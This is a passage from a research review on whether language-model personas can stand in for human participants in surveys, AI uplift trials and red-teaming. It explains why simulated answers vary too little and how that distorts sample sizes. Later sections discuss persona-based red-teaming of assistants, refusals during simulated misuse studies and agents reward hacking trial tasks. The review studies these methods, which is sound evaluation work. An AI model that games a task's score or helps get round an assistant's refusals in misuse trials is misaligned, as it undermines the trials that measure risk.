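| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Drawing each answer independently is a deliberately crude method. It picks every answer at random, in proportion to how many people gave it, so it may well produce an atheist who prays every day. All six language models still did worse than this method in the main test. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because they did not have the real answer shares that the method used. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also adjusted the models' answers until the shares for each question matched the human ones. The models then beat the independent draws but did not beat either of the other two statistical methods. Part of their error therefore came from how they combined answers within each simulated person.

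The models went wrong in different ways. Llama 3.3's simulated respondents clustered around typical people, and unusual people in the human sample had no match. On the Election Studies, GPT-5.4-nano also produced respondents who resembled nobody in the human sample.

Running more personas helps little. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that scale still fell short of a second human sample. Extending the trend suggests they would need 500,000 to 700,000 to match it, although such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide.

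A stricter test compares each simulated answer with the real answer of the person it is supposed to represent. In Taiwan, the best language model got 52.1% of the answers right. Always giving the most common answer would have got 46.6% right, so knowing 28 of a person's other opinions added 5.5 percentage points. A random forest, a standard statistical method, got 58.3% right using the same information after training on about 960 other respondents.

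When simulated respondents are given only demographic facts, their answers can have almost no correlation with those of the real people they represent. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used the European Social Survey to compare simulated answers with predictions from a simple regression on age, gender, education, income and political leaning. Within countries, the regression's predictions typically had a correlation of 0.21 with people's real answers, while the simulated answers averaged 0.03. The regression did best at predicting how comfortably people felt they could live on their income, but on that question the simulated answers had a slightly negative correlation with the real ones.

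The European personas with personal values did better, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, but a regression on the same facts reached 0.44. The personas therefore contained useful information that the models did not use. However, the regression was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, which a team planning a new kind of trial would not have.

### Why the variation disappears

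A short persona leaves out most of what makes people differ. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) points out that even large collections of personas tend to rely on demographics or brief identity cues and omit values, psychological traits and habits. Demographic facts are weak evidence of opinion. In the Taiwanese survey, a statistical model using only demographics predicted people's answers correctly 47.0% of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer. Even all 31 facts in a European persona, including the values, explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers.

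Thin personas explain why a simulated respondent seldom matches the real one, but not why simulated answers vary too little. Thousands of real people fit the description of a 47-year-old Polish woman with a job and three people in her household, and they disagree about most things. If the model sampled from their answers in the right proportions, its answers would vary as much as real people's do.

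If a model always gave the exact average answer of the people who fit a persona, its answers would vary less than real people's. The ratio of simulated to human SD would be √R², where R² is the share of the variation between people that the personas explain. For the European personas, that is √0.19, or about 0.44. Any method that makes a single best guess has this problem. In the Taiwanese study, the random forest was the most accurate method, but its SD ratio was only 0.72, lower than that of two of the language models.

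#### Giving the most likely answer

Li and colleagues argue that training rewards a model for giving the most common answer. Suppose a share p of people hold one of two views, and the model expresses that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a random person's is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

If 60% of people hold a view, a simulated respondent that expresses it 60% of the time will match a randomly chosen person 52% of the time, while one that always expresses it will match 60% of the time. Whenever a majority holds the view, always expressing it gives the most matches, so the minority view disappears from the simulated responses. With more than two options, the best strategy is to always choose the most common one.

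To test this, Li and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, so the results didn't depend on random sampling. GPT-4 put nearly all the probability on one answer for most groups. The smallest Llama model was less accurate and gave more varied answers, as the argument implies.

But the test doesn't fully support the explanation. If GPT-4 had always given each group's most common answer on abortion, it would have matched respondents' answers 77% of the time, averaged over the groups, but it matched only 55%. GPT-4 did settle on a single answer, but often not the most common one. When the persona included religion, GPT-4's main answer switched from allowing abortion as a personal choice to allowing it only in cases such as rape or danger to the woman's life.

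The proof also assumes that training counts only exact matches. But in the first and longest stage of training, a model's score depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next. Under that scoring, a model does best on a 60–40 split by assigning probabilities of 60% and 40%, which would preserve the minority answer. The argument therefore fits the later stages of training better.

#### Training the model to be an assistant

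In those later stages, known as post-training, developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites Kirk and colleagues, who found that this reward training made a model's output considerably less diverse than training on example answers did. It also cites Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 certain social science questions and got almost the same answer every time.

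Ku and colleagues tested one part of post-training by removing the models' tendency to refuse requests and repeating the survey. The SD ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for OpenAI's open-weight model, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma. None of the three became more accurate. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to be a general cause of narrow answers. But removing refusals leaves most of post-training in place, so a cleaner test would give one model the same survey before and after all of its post-training.

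#### Reading too much into the persona

Many teams have a language model write the personas, which can add distortions. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with responses written by people, and found that the models gave too much prominence to race and overused culturally coded language. A model answering as one of these personas is therefore working from a caricature. But model-written text can't be the main cause of the lost variation, because the European personas also lost variation, and they consisted only of people's own survey answers.

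The European study divides the variation in answers into the part that the persona explains and the part it doesn't, scaled so that the total for real people is 1.

| | Explained by the persona | Everything else | Total | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.78 |

Gemini's SD ratio of 0.93 comes from two large errors that mostly offset each other. The simulation lost more than two-thirds of the variation that the persona doesn't explain, but tripled the differences between types of people. An SD ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't show that a simulation reproduces the variation between people accurately.

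The models relied heavily on whichever persona fact was closest in meaning to the question. Their answers about whether children should learn obedience depended largely on whether the persona valued following rules, and the differences between personas were about five times as large as those between the corresponding people. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25% in people's. The country people lived in predicted their answers better than caring about nature did.

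A further experiment removed the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini's personas. This eliminated about half of the variation due to the persona, which confirms that those facts had been shaping the answers. The model then relied on a few of the remaining facts.

The same could happen with a simulated novice who "gave up science at sixteen". Some real people who fit that description are good with their hands, while others can't follow a recipe. A model that gives too much weight to the phrase could make nearly all the simulated novices fail.

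Some of the human variation in the "everything else" column is inconsistency, since people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. But inconsistency alone could explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

### Adding noise or restoring differences

Adding random noise can bring an SD ratio up to 1 without making a simulation any better. The narrow simulation of Asha, Ben and the others had an SD of only 1, but it put them in nearly the right order, so its correlation with the real answers was 0.99. In a large sample of this kind, adding a random number with an SD of 3.4 to each answer would give the correct spread but cut the correlation to about 0.28, because most of the variation between answers would then be random.

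Running each persona several times shows how much of the spread is noise of this kind. In the European study, GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. Any two runs gave the same answer about 70% of the time. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona doesn't explain, so repeated runs recovered little of the missing variation.

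Raising the model's temperature doesn't recover much of the lost variation either. Kumagae and Kaneko varied it from 0.1 to 1.5, and their measure of how well the simulation covered real people changed by at most 0.033 for any model. Higher temperatures made the simulated respondents more varied but less like any real person, so most of the added variety did not reflect differences between real people.

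#### Interviews and digital twins

Giving the model more information about each person is a better remedy in principle, because it can restore real differences between people. Park and colleagues gave language models the transcripts of their two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these agents reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, compared with about 70% for agents given only demographic facts.

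These percentages are relative to how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that gets 68% right scores 85%. This is fair, since a model can't be expected to predict people's answers better than they can themselves. But the score doesn't measure how much answers vary between people, and an agent can do well by getting the common answers right. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues warn that such agents may misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

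Basing simulated respondents on interviews doesn't make them a replacement for real ones either. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports on a survey of 996 Americans by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The researchers simulated the participants using increasing amounts of information, from none to full interview transcripts, and concluded that the method suits exploratory research but not measurement.

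Digital twins are personas built from a large amount of data about one real person, often from long questionnaires. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), for example, each agent has about 175 of a real person's survey answers. Peng and colleagues ran the most extensive test, which *Answering the persona, not the person* summarises. Across 19 preregistered studies, the twins' answers correlated with those of their real counterparts at about 0.2 on average, and the twins varied less than the people did. Richer data helped the twins reflect how people differed relative to one another, but not reproduce their exact answers.

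Kumagae and Kaneko found a similar, partial benefit. In their main test, the prompt for each question included up to three of the simulated respondent's own earlier answers. Including all the earlier answers improved coverage for every model on both surveys, and in two of the twelve cases the model then did significantly better than independent draws. No language model did as well as the statistical model of linked answers. Larger models from OpenAI and Google also mostly did better than the small ones, but their simulated respondents still clustered around the typical person.

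The main drawback of using twins for an uplift trial is that someone has to interview or survey each real participant before the simulation can start. A two-hour interview takes half as long as one laboratory session in the Active Site trial, and the team would still have to establish whether it provides any useful information about how well the person handles a pipette.

#### Working with whole distributions

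Another approach is fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model further on real survey results so that it learns what share of a group gives each answer, including the rare ones. Suh and colleagues, whom Ku and colleagues cite, did this with a large collection of survey data. This training targets the lack of variation in answers to single questions, but it is less certain to produce realistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted their models' answer shares to match the human ones, which is in effect what perfect fine-tuning of this sort would do, and the simulated respondents still combined answers in unrealistic ways.

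A team can also ask a model to estimate how many out of 100 people with a given profile would choose each answer. This keeps the model from giving its most probable answer every time, but it works only if the estimated distribution is accurate. In the abortion study, GPT-4's probabilities were far too concentrated.

Another method has reproduced the spread of human answers more successfully. The model answers in its own words instead of choosing a number, and software compares the text with sample statements for each point on the scale. An answer such as "I might try it if it were cheaper" can count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that Maier and colleagues tested this on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated distributions were realistic, and the method ranked the products about 90% as reliably as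 a repeat of the human survey would have. The products were all of one kind, but this is good evidence that some of the narrowness comes from making a model pick a single number.

A realistic distribution is enough if the team needs only the spread of answers to a single question, such as how confident novices feel before a trial starts. It doesn't show whether the confident novices are also patient, or which novices would still be attending in week six.

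## Can a persona behave like a novice or a red-teamer?

An uplift trial measures what people can do, but a language model playing a novice still has everything it learned in training, because the persona prompt only instructs it to act as if it lacked that knowledge.

Suppose the 20-year-old history student is in the AI arm of the bicycle trial. A real student might type "gears broken, what do I do". A model playing the student may avoid every technical term and still mention that the lever moves freely and the cable has come apart near the handlebar, which is the information needed to diagnose the fault. If the assistant wrongly recommends a brake cable, the real student will probably try to fit one, but the model may spot the mistake. The student may also go home after an hour, whereas the model continues until the program stops it.

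### Ignorance on request

The control arm is even more awkward. The people in it should be working without AI, but in a simulation a language model plays every one of them. Let s be the true success rate in an arm, and k the share of failures that the model's own knowledge turns into successes. The simulated success rate is then

s + k × (1 − s).

If k is 0.5 in both arms, the bicycle trial's true rates of 20% and 30% become 60% and 65%. The difference falls from 10 percentage points to 5, and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.08. A model that can't avoid using its own knowledge will therefore make AI access look less useful than it is. Personas that follow the assistant's advice too faithfully would make it look more useful than it is.

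Aher, Arriaga and Kalai called the problem "hyper-accuracy distortion" in a 2023 paper on replicating human studies with language models. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the possibility that more capable models are worse at simulating people, whose decisions are often far from optimal. If you ask a hundred people to guess the height of the Eiffel Tower, most will be wrong, some of them wildly, but a hundred personas may all say 330 metres. The simulated Baltimore residents showed the same fault when nearly all of them knew a neighbourhood that most real residents had never heard of.

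Li and colleagues built SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 published studies of how people handle online security and privacy. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 check whether simulated participants' answers relate to one another as real participants' answers did in the original studies. Online security is a reasonable comparison for an uplift trial because people usually treat it as a side issue and take shortcuts. The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100 across all the tests.

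Bigger models often did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's score (59 with more, 60 with less). These results fit hyper-accuracy distortion but don't establish it, since the benchmark doesn't measure how much of each model's own knowledge showed up in its answers.

The behaviour scores are also less impressive than they look. Each of these tests compares two versions of a scenario, and the score depends on how many times more common a behaviour is among simulated participants in the version where real people showed it more. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, scores 50. The median score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. The formula also ignores the size of the human effect, so a simulation that exaggerates the effect scores higher than one that matches it.

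Individual results depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the personas. In one case, they tested whether people give more truthful details to a website that displays a link to its privacy policy. Personas with a general attitude to privacy gave false details almost every time, with or without the link. Personas with traits chosen for this scenario gave false details 100 times out of 100 without the link and 21 times with it. Li and colleagues consider this a close match to the published effect, but I would be more cautious.

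Choosing a persona's traits to fit an experiment can build part of the expected result into the persona. When personas were built this way, 754 of 759 gave the top answer to a question about shredding personal documents. In an uplift trial, describing a novice as someone who "misreads instructions and gives up easily" would certainly lower the success rate, but the size of the drop would depend on the persona's wording, not on evidence about novices.

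Prompts can make models behave slightly more like ordinary people. When Li and colleagues told four models to weigh convenience and effort against risk, the average score rose by 2.6 points. The prompt raised scores on behaviour but slightly lowered them on attitudes, where people tend to give more idealistic answers than their conduct justifies.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The closest thing to a test of a simulated AI arm comes from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent uses a database and a set of company rules to handle requests such as returning an order. A second language model normally plays the customer, but two research groups replaced it with real people and kept the agent the same.

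Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing users, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful of them. That 14-point gap is larger than the 10-point uplift in the bicycle trial.

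The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at the start and complaining less when something went wrong. The table compares people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

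Most of these figures are approximate because software counted them by searching for particular words. The row on uncertainty is the most relevant to uplift trials. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o sounded unsure twice as often as people did, yet it was easier to serve. A model can easily sound unsure, but a real beginner is often confidently wrong.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at how the gap varies with task difficulty. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these 18 tasks.

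The agent's success rate was 45.2% with American participants, close to its average of 50% with simulated customers, which was set by design. But at a typical difficulty level, the two rates differed by 15 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

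Part of the first result may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task will land in the 0% group. This kind of luck doesn't explain the second result as easily. The agent averaged 68% over all the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so if it succeeded on a task three times out of five, it would, if anything, tend to do better on a repeat. However, each level contained only three tasks.

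The simulation also matched some groups better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The gap is the average difference between human and simulated success rates across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
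| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Each group had about 40 people, which leaves fewer than 30 conversations per difficulty level. With so few, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 5 to 8 points even with perfect simulated customers, so the ranking of the countries is unreliable. The American dialect result is more reliable. Across all ages, the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the agent itself served the second group significantly worse. The forecast for a trial that recruits from a mixed population could therefore be tolerable for some participants and poor for others.

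Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and judged who had caused each failure. The customer was at fault in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. A team rehearsing a trial most needs to know about the participants' own failures. If it studied the simulated failures, it would spend too much time on the assistant's mistakes and too little on instructions that people ignore or misunderstand.

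Both studies used the benchmark's automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task, but in Zhou and colleagues' study, participants thought 71% of the conversations that failed this check had succeeded. The tasks were also short errands that needed no special skill, so the studies test how models converse more than how well they imitate ignorance.

#### Better prompts and weaker models

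Telling the model what it gets wrong has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they asked simulated customers to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the worst-matched groups.

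A team could instead use a model that actually knows less. SP-ABCBench gives this idea some support, since small models often beat large ones. However, when Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, most of them small, the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, so the lower success rate is not evidence of realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. There is no particular reason to expect a weak model's mistakes to resemble a novice's.

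### How novices used AI in the Active Site trial

A simulated AI arm would have to reproduce the usage recorded in the Active Site trial. People in the trial's AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. Individual use varied widely over the eight weeks, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two people left within 48 hours without using the models at all.

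Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of the arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether a flask of cells looks healthy. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Claude's records did not include uploaded files and the count leaves them out. A simulated participant responds whenever the program gives it a turn, so it would never go a week without using the assistant unless somebody programmed it to.

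Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Each additional standard deviation of use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a considerable benefit or some harm. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions. The trial therefore doesn't support building a simulation in which more conversation reliably brings more success.

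The DNA assembly task shows why it matters whether a persona can spot bad advice. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. A simulated novice that quietly corrected the assistant's errors would have shown a large benefit on this task, which the trial's designers also wrongly expected.

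A team can easily test whether personas behave like novices by planting a few wrong answers in the assistant's replies and counting how often the personas object. If they object to most of the wrong answers, they know too much to stand in for novices. If they accept all of them, the team still needs to know how often real novices would notice the errors.

Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI arm also became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that the models would have helped. Simulated users would probably not reproduce the disappointment in the AI arm. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the customer service conversations, it was consistently more willing than people to use the agent again.

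### What has no simulated counterpart

Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think that handling cells without contaminating them, and judging their health by eye, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. A persona can't practice these physical skills, and if another language model determines whether its cells survive, the success rate only reflects that model's assumptions about novices.

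Simulating fatigue and dropout raises a similar problem. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed 35 to 40 minutes for their four tasks, whereas the laboratory trial ran for 156 hours. A program can make 2% of the personas quit every week, or shorten their messages during the afternoon, but the team has to choose those numbers, and the results will reflect them. The team can use the simulation to test how a 16% dropout rate would affect the analysis, but not to find out whether that rate is likely.

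Motive is even harder to simulate. The laboratory participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. In misuse research, such participants are already proxies for attackers with quite different incentives, and a persona would only imitate the proxy. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also pointed out that participants know whether they have access to AI, and that their expectations of it can affect the results. A model may respond to the same information, but there is no reason to assume that it will do so in the same way or to the same degree.

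#### Refusals on both sides of the conversation

In a simulated misuse study, the assistant may refuse a request, as it would with a real participant. The model playing the participant may also refuse to play the role.

Suppose that without refusals, 20% of personas would succeed at a sensitive task alone and 30% would succeed with AI. If the participant model refuses to continue in 30% of the AI-arm runs and none of the control runs, and the team counts these refusals as failures, success with AI falls to 21%. The measured uplift shrinks from 10 points to 1, even though the assistant is the same. Excluding the refused runs doesn't fix this if the model refuses mainly when a persona is determined or asks direct questions, because the remaining personas will be unusually timid.

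A simulated participant may not react to the assistant's refusals as a person would. Half of the people who had AI in the RAND hacking trial met refusals, and many had to follow up repeatedly. GPT-4o changed strategy more than twice as often as people did in the customer service study, and simulated customers were slower to push back. A simulation could therefore overstate how well refusals deter people. The team should at least record whether the assistant or the model playing the participant refused, and report the two kinds of refusal separately.

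### Personas as red-teamers

A persona doesn't have to resemble a typical attacker to be useful for red-teaming. If it gets harmful output from a model, the weakness is real no matter who found it. The persona does need to be realistic if a team wants to know how easily a particular kind of attacker would succeed, or wants to take reassurance from a failed search for weaknesses.

Such a team must first say which attacker it means. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that misuse evaluations routinely leave this unstated, and proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing a persona would force a team to do this, which is useful in itself.

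However, the model can't act out most of the attributes on the list. Telling it that it has a large budget and two years doesn't give it equipment or make it wait. A conversation can express sophistication and prior knowledge most directly, but these are also the attributes that the model's own knowledge distorts. Motive is not among the six attributes, although two people with the same skills and money may differ greatly in how long they persist.

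Researchers have already proposed using personas for red-teaming, and one group calls them "crash dummies" for security tests. Li and colleagues, who built SP-ABCBench, point out that hardly anyone has checked such simulations against real behaviour. In their tests, personas often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in an idealised way, which makes them a poor starting point for imitating someone who wants to break the rules.

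For red-teaming, the range of approaches matters as much as the number of successes. The following results are invented.

| | 30 people | 30 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 300 |
| Successful attempts | 15 | 30 |
| Different approaches tried | 24 | 7 |
| Approaches that worked at least once | 6 | 2 |

The personas succeeded twice as often, but they found only two approaches that worked, while people found six. Even if both were among those six, a developer who fixed only what the personas found would release a model still vulnerable to at least four approaches. None of the studies above compares a persona red team with a human one in this way, so we don't know whether the real gap is as wide. The uniformity of simulated customers suggests that personas would try fewer approaches than people.

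A proper comparison would also report results for each participant. In the Active Site trial the same few people kept succeeding, and if red-teaming is similar, a few participants will make most of the discoveries. Thirty personas played by one model may try much the same things, so adding more of them may produce more attempts but few new ideas. Using several models should help somewhat, because models differ in how they treat an assistant. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

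### Has anyone rehearsed a trial this way?

No published uplift or red-teaming study appears to have been piloted on personas. Hong and colleagues mention "pilot simulations" in their sample-size calculation, but these were statistical simulations that used assumed success rates for each task and involved no simulated people. Some teams may have tried personas without saying so, since three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were never meant for publication.

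In "AI-Accelerated Research Methods", Paskov and colleagues report that an interviewee at an AI company suggested using AI agents as additional participants in pilot studies. They think this could reveal fragile task designs, unintended ways of using the materials, and reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task). They also mention exploring behaviour across varied simulated profiles, but warn that agents may not behave like people and should complement human participants rather than replace them. They don't name any trial that has done this.

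Finding the faults on that list doesn't require a convincing novice. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had trouble with their biology questions because some participants found them online. An agent with web access might well have found the same pages before the trial began. A team looking for such faults should drop the novice persona and let the agent be as resourceful as it can, because one participant who finds a shortcut can share it with the rest.

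## How would missing variation distort sample size, power and predicted uplift?

Rehearsing a trial on personas that are too alike can lead the team to recruit too few people. As long as the team assigns real people to the arms at random, the difference between the arms is still an unbiased estimate of the uplift. But if the trial is too small, that estimate is imprecise, and when it is statistically significant, it usually exaggerates the effect.

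In the bicycle trial, AI raises success from 20% to 30%. With 100 people in each arm, the estimated difference has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of about 6 points, so an estimate has to reach about 12 points to be significant. A trial that found the true difference of 10 points would count as inconclusive. Trials that reached significance would report a difference of about 16 points on average.

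Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. Here it is 1.6. At 80% power it is only 1.12, but it becomes a problem once power falls below 50%. A large sample doesn't always prevent exaggeration. They discuss a study of 2,972 Americans in which the first child of the most attractive parents was a girl 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. Research on births suggests that any real difference is well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from that study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

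These calculations require a value for the true effect, which researchers rarely have. According to *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Gelman has since said that the calculations are mainly of rhetorical value and that he would not use them in practice. They work well for invented examples, where we choose the true effect.

The uplift estimate becomes biased only if the team pools simulated participants with real ones. Suppose it adds 1,000 personas to each arm of the bicycle trial, and the model's own knowledge lets 60% of them succeed without AI and 65% with it. The combined success rates are 56% and 62%, so the estimated uplift falls from 10 points to 5.5. The standard error falls from 6 points to 2, so the biased estimate looks three times as precise as the original. Pooling is safe only with a correction that removes this bias.

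The worked examples below use invented inputs, except where they draw on a named study's data. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, planned for 90% power.

### Test scores

Suppose a trial ends with an exam marked out of 100. Novices' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and AI raises the average by 8. For two arms of equal size, the standard formula in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* becomes

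n = 2(z_a + z_b)² × σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of people per arm, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect. The value of z_a depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 here, while z_b depends on the power and is 1.28. The trial needs 132 people per arm.

If the team takes the standard deviation from personas with an SD ratio of r, it puts rσ into the formula instead of σ. The planned sample is then r² times the size it should be, so personas with half the human spread lead to a quarter of the necessary participants. The true power is approximately

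Φ(3.24r − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

| SD ratio | Planned people per arm | True power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 90% | 1.06 |
| 0.85 | 95 | 79% | 1.1 |
| 0.67 | 59 | 58% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 0.24 | 8 | 12% | 3.1 |

The personas in the Taiwanese election survey had average ratios between 0.67 and 0.85, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found an average of 0.24 in Singapore. Those ratios are for opinions, and we don't know what they would be for exam scores or laboratory skill.

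A small human pilot compares well with personas as a way to estimate the standard deviation (SD). Teare and colleagues found that a team that estimates the SD from a pilot of at least 20 people and plans for 90% power has at least a 76% chance of achieving true power of 80% or more. If the personas' SD is less than about 0.86 times the human SD, a persona-based plan with the same 90% target will have less than 80% power, however many personas the team runs.

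Researchers also misjudge the spread when they don't use language models. *Sample Size Calculation* (Tavernier and Giraudeau, 2015) describes a trial of two diets whose designers assumed a standard deviation of 0.52 for cholesterol and observed 0.78. They had planned for 60 people per arm but needed 142, and the trial had 45% power instead of 80%. Tavernier and Giraudeau also took the errors in 21 published trials and simulated their effect on thousands of others. Power fell below 60% in 23% of the simulated trials but exceeded 90% in 41%, because designers sometimes overestimate the spread. Personas usually understate it, so teams that relied on them would tend to run trials that are too small.

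#### When the effect is wrong too

A team can avoid the problem by planning in standard deviations instead of points. If it wants to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, σ cancels out of the formula and the trial needs 132 people per arm, regardless of how much the personas' scores varied. The simulated spread then matters only when the team converts the effect into points. If the personas' standard deviation is 10 but the human participants' is 20, the team will think that its trial can detect an effect of 4 points, when the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 8.

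The error gets worse if the team also takes the effect size from a simulation that exaggerates it. If the plan assumes half the true spread and twice the true effect, the trial will have one-sixteenth of the necessary participants. That is nine people per arm, which gives about 13% power.

The two errors can also cancel out in the sample size calculation. Suppose AI brings everyone who would have scored below average up to the average and does nothing for the rest. This raises the mean by 0.4 standard deviations, or 8 points among real people. If personas have half the spread, the low scorers start closer to the average, so the mean rises by only 4 points. The predicted uplift is half what it should be, but the sample size is correct because the effect and the spread have shrunk by the same factor.

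Researchers can mistake a narrow spread for an advantage. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a formula for the number of simulated answers needed to match the statistical strength of a human study. The formula multiplies the human sample size by the ratio of simulated to human variance, which is r², and then adjusts for bias. At an SD ratio of 0.24, and before the adjustment, eight simulated answers would replace 132 people. Under this procedure, researchers stop if the simulated answers vary more than ten times as much as human ones, but there is no lower limit, so very few answers would seem to be enough when the simulated participants all answer almost identically.

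### Pass or fail

Most uplift trials count successes instead of averaging scores. A simple way to connect the two is to assume that skill follows a normal distribution and that everyone above some threshold succeeds. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* describes the same model for medical measurements. The treatment moves everyone's average by the same amount, and the difference between the arms is the change in the share of people beyond the threshold. In symbols,

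success rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / σ),

where t is the threshold, μ is average skill and σ is the spread of skill.

If 6.6% of people complete a task without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and skill is normally distributed, the task requires skill about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If AI raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation, 15.7% succeed. Personas might have the right average skill and gain the same amount from AI, but vary half as much. The required skill would then be three of their standard deviations above the average, so only 0.13% would succeed without AI and 2.2% with it.

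The table adds a medium and an easy task. The last column gives the sample size a team would plan for based on each pair of success rates, rounded to the nearest five.

| Task and participants | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, real people | 6.6% | 15.7% | 9 points | 2.4 | 245 |
| Hard, personas | 0.13% | 2.2% | 2 points | 17 | 555 |
| Medium, real people | 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 | 135 |
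| Medium, personas | 50% | 84% | 34 points | 1.7 | 35 |
| Easy, real people | 75% | 88% | 13 points | 1.2 | 185 |
| Easy, personas | 91% | 99% | 8 points | 1.1 | 150 |

On the hard task, the missing variation makes the uplift look much larger as a ratio and much smaller as a difference. On the easy task, it shrinks both measures, because nearly all the personas succeed even without AI. It can also distort the sample size in either direction. A team planning a trial of the medium task would recruit about a quarter of the people it needs. A team planning a trial of the hard task would recruit more than twice as many as it needs, or might drop the task because it looked impossible.

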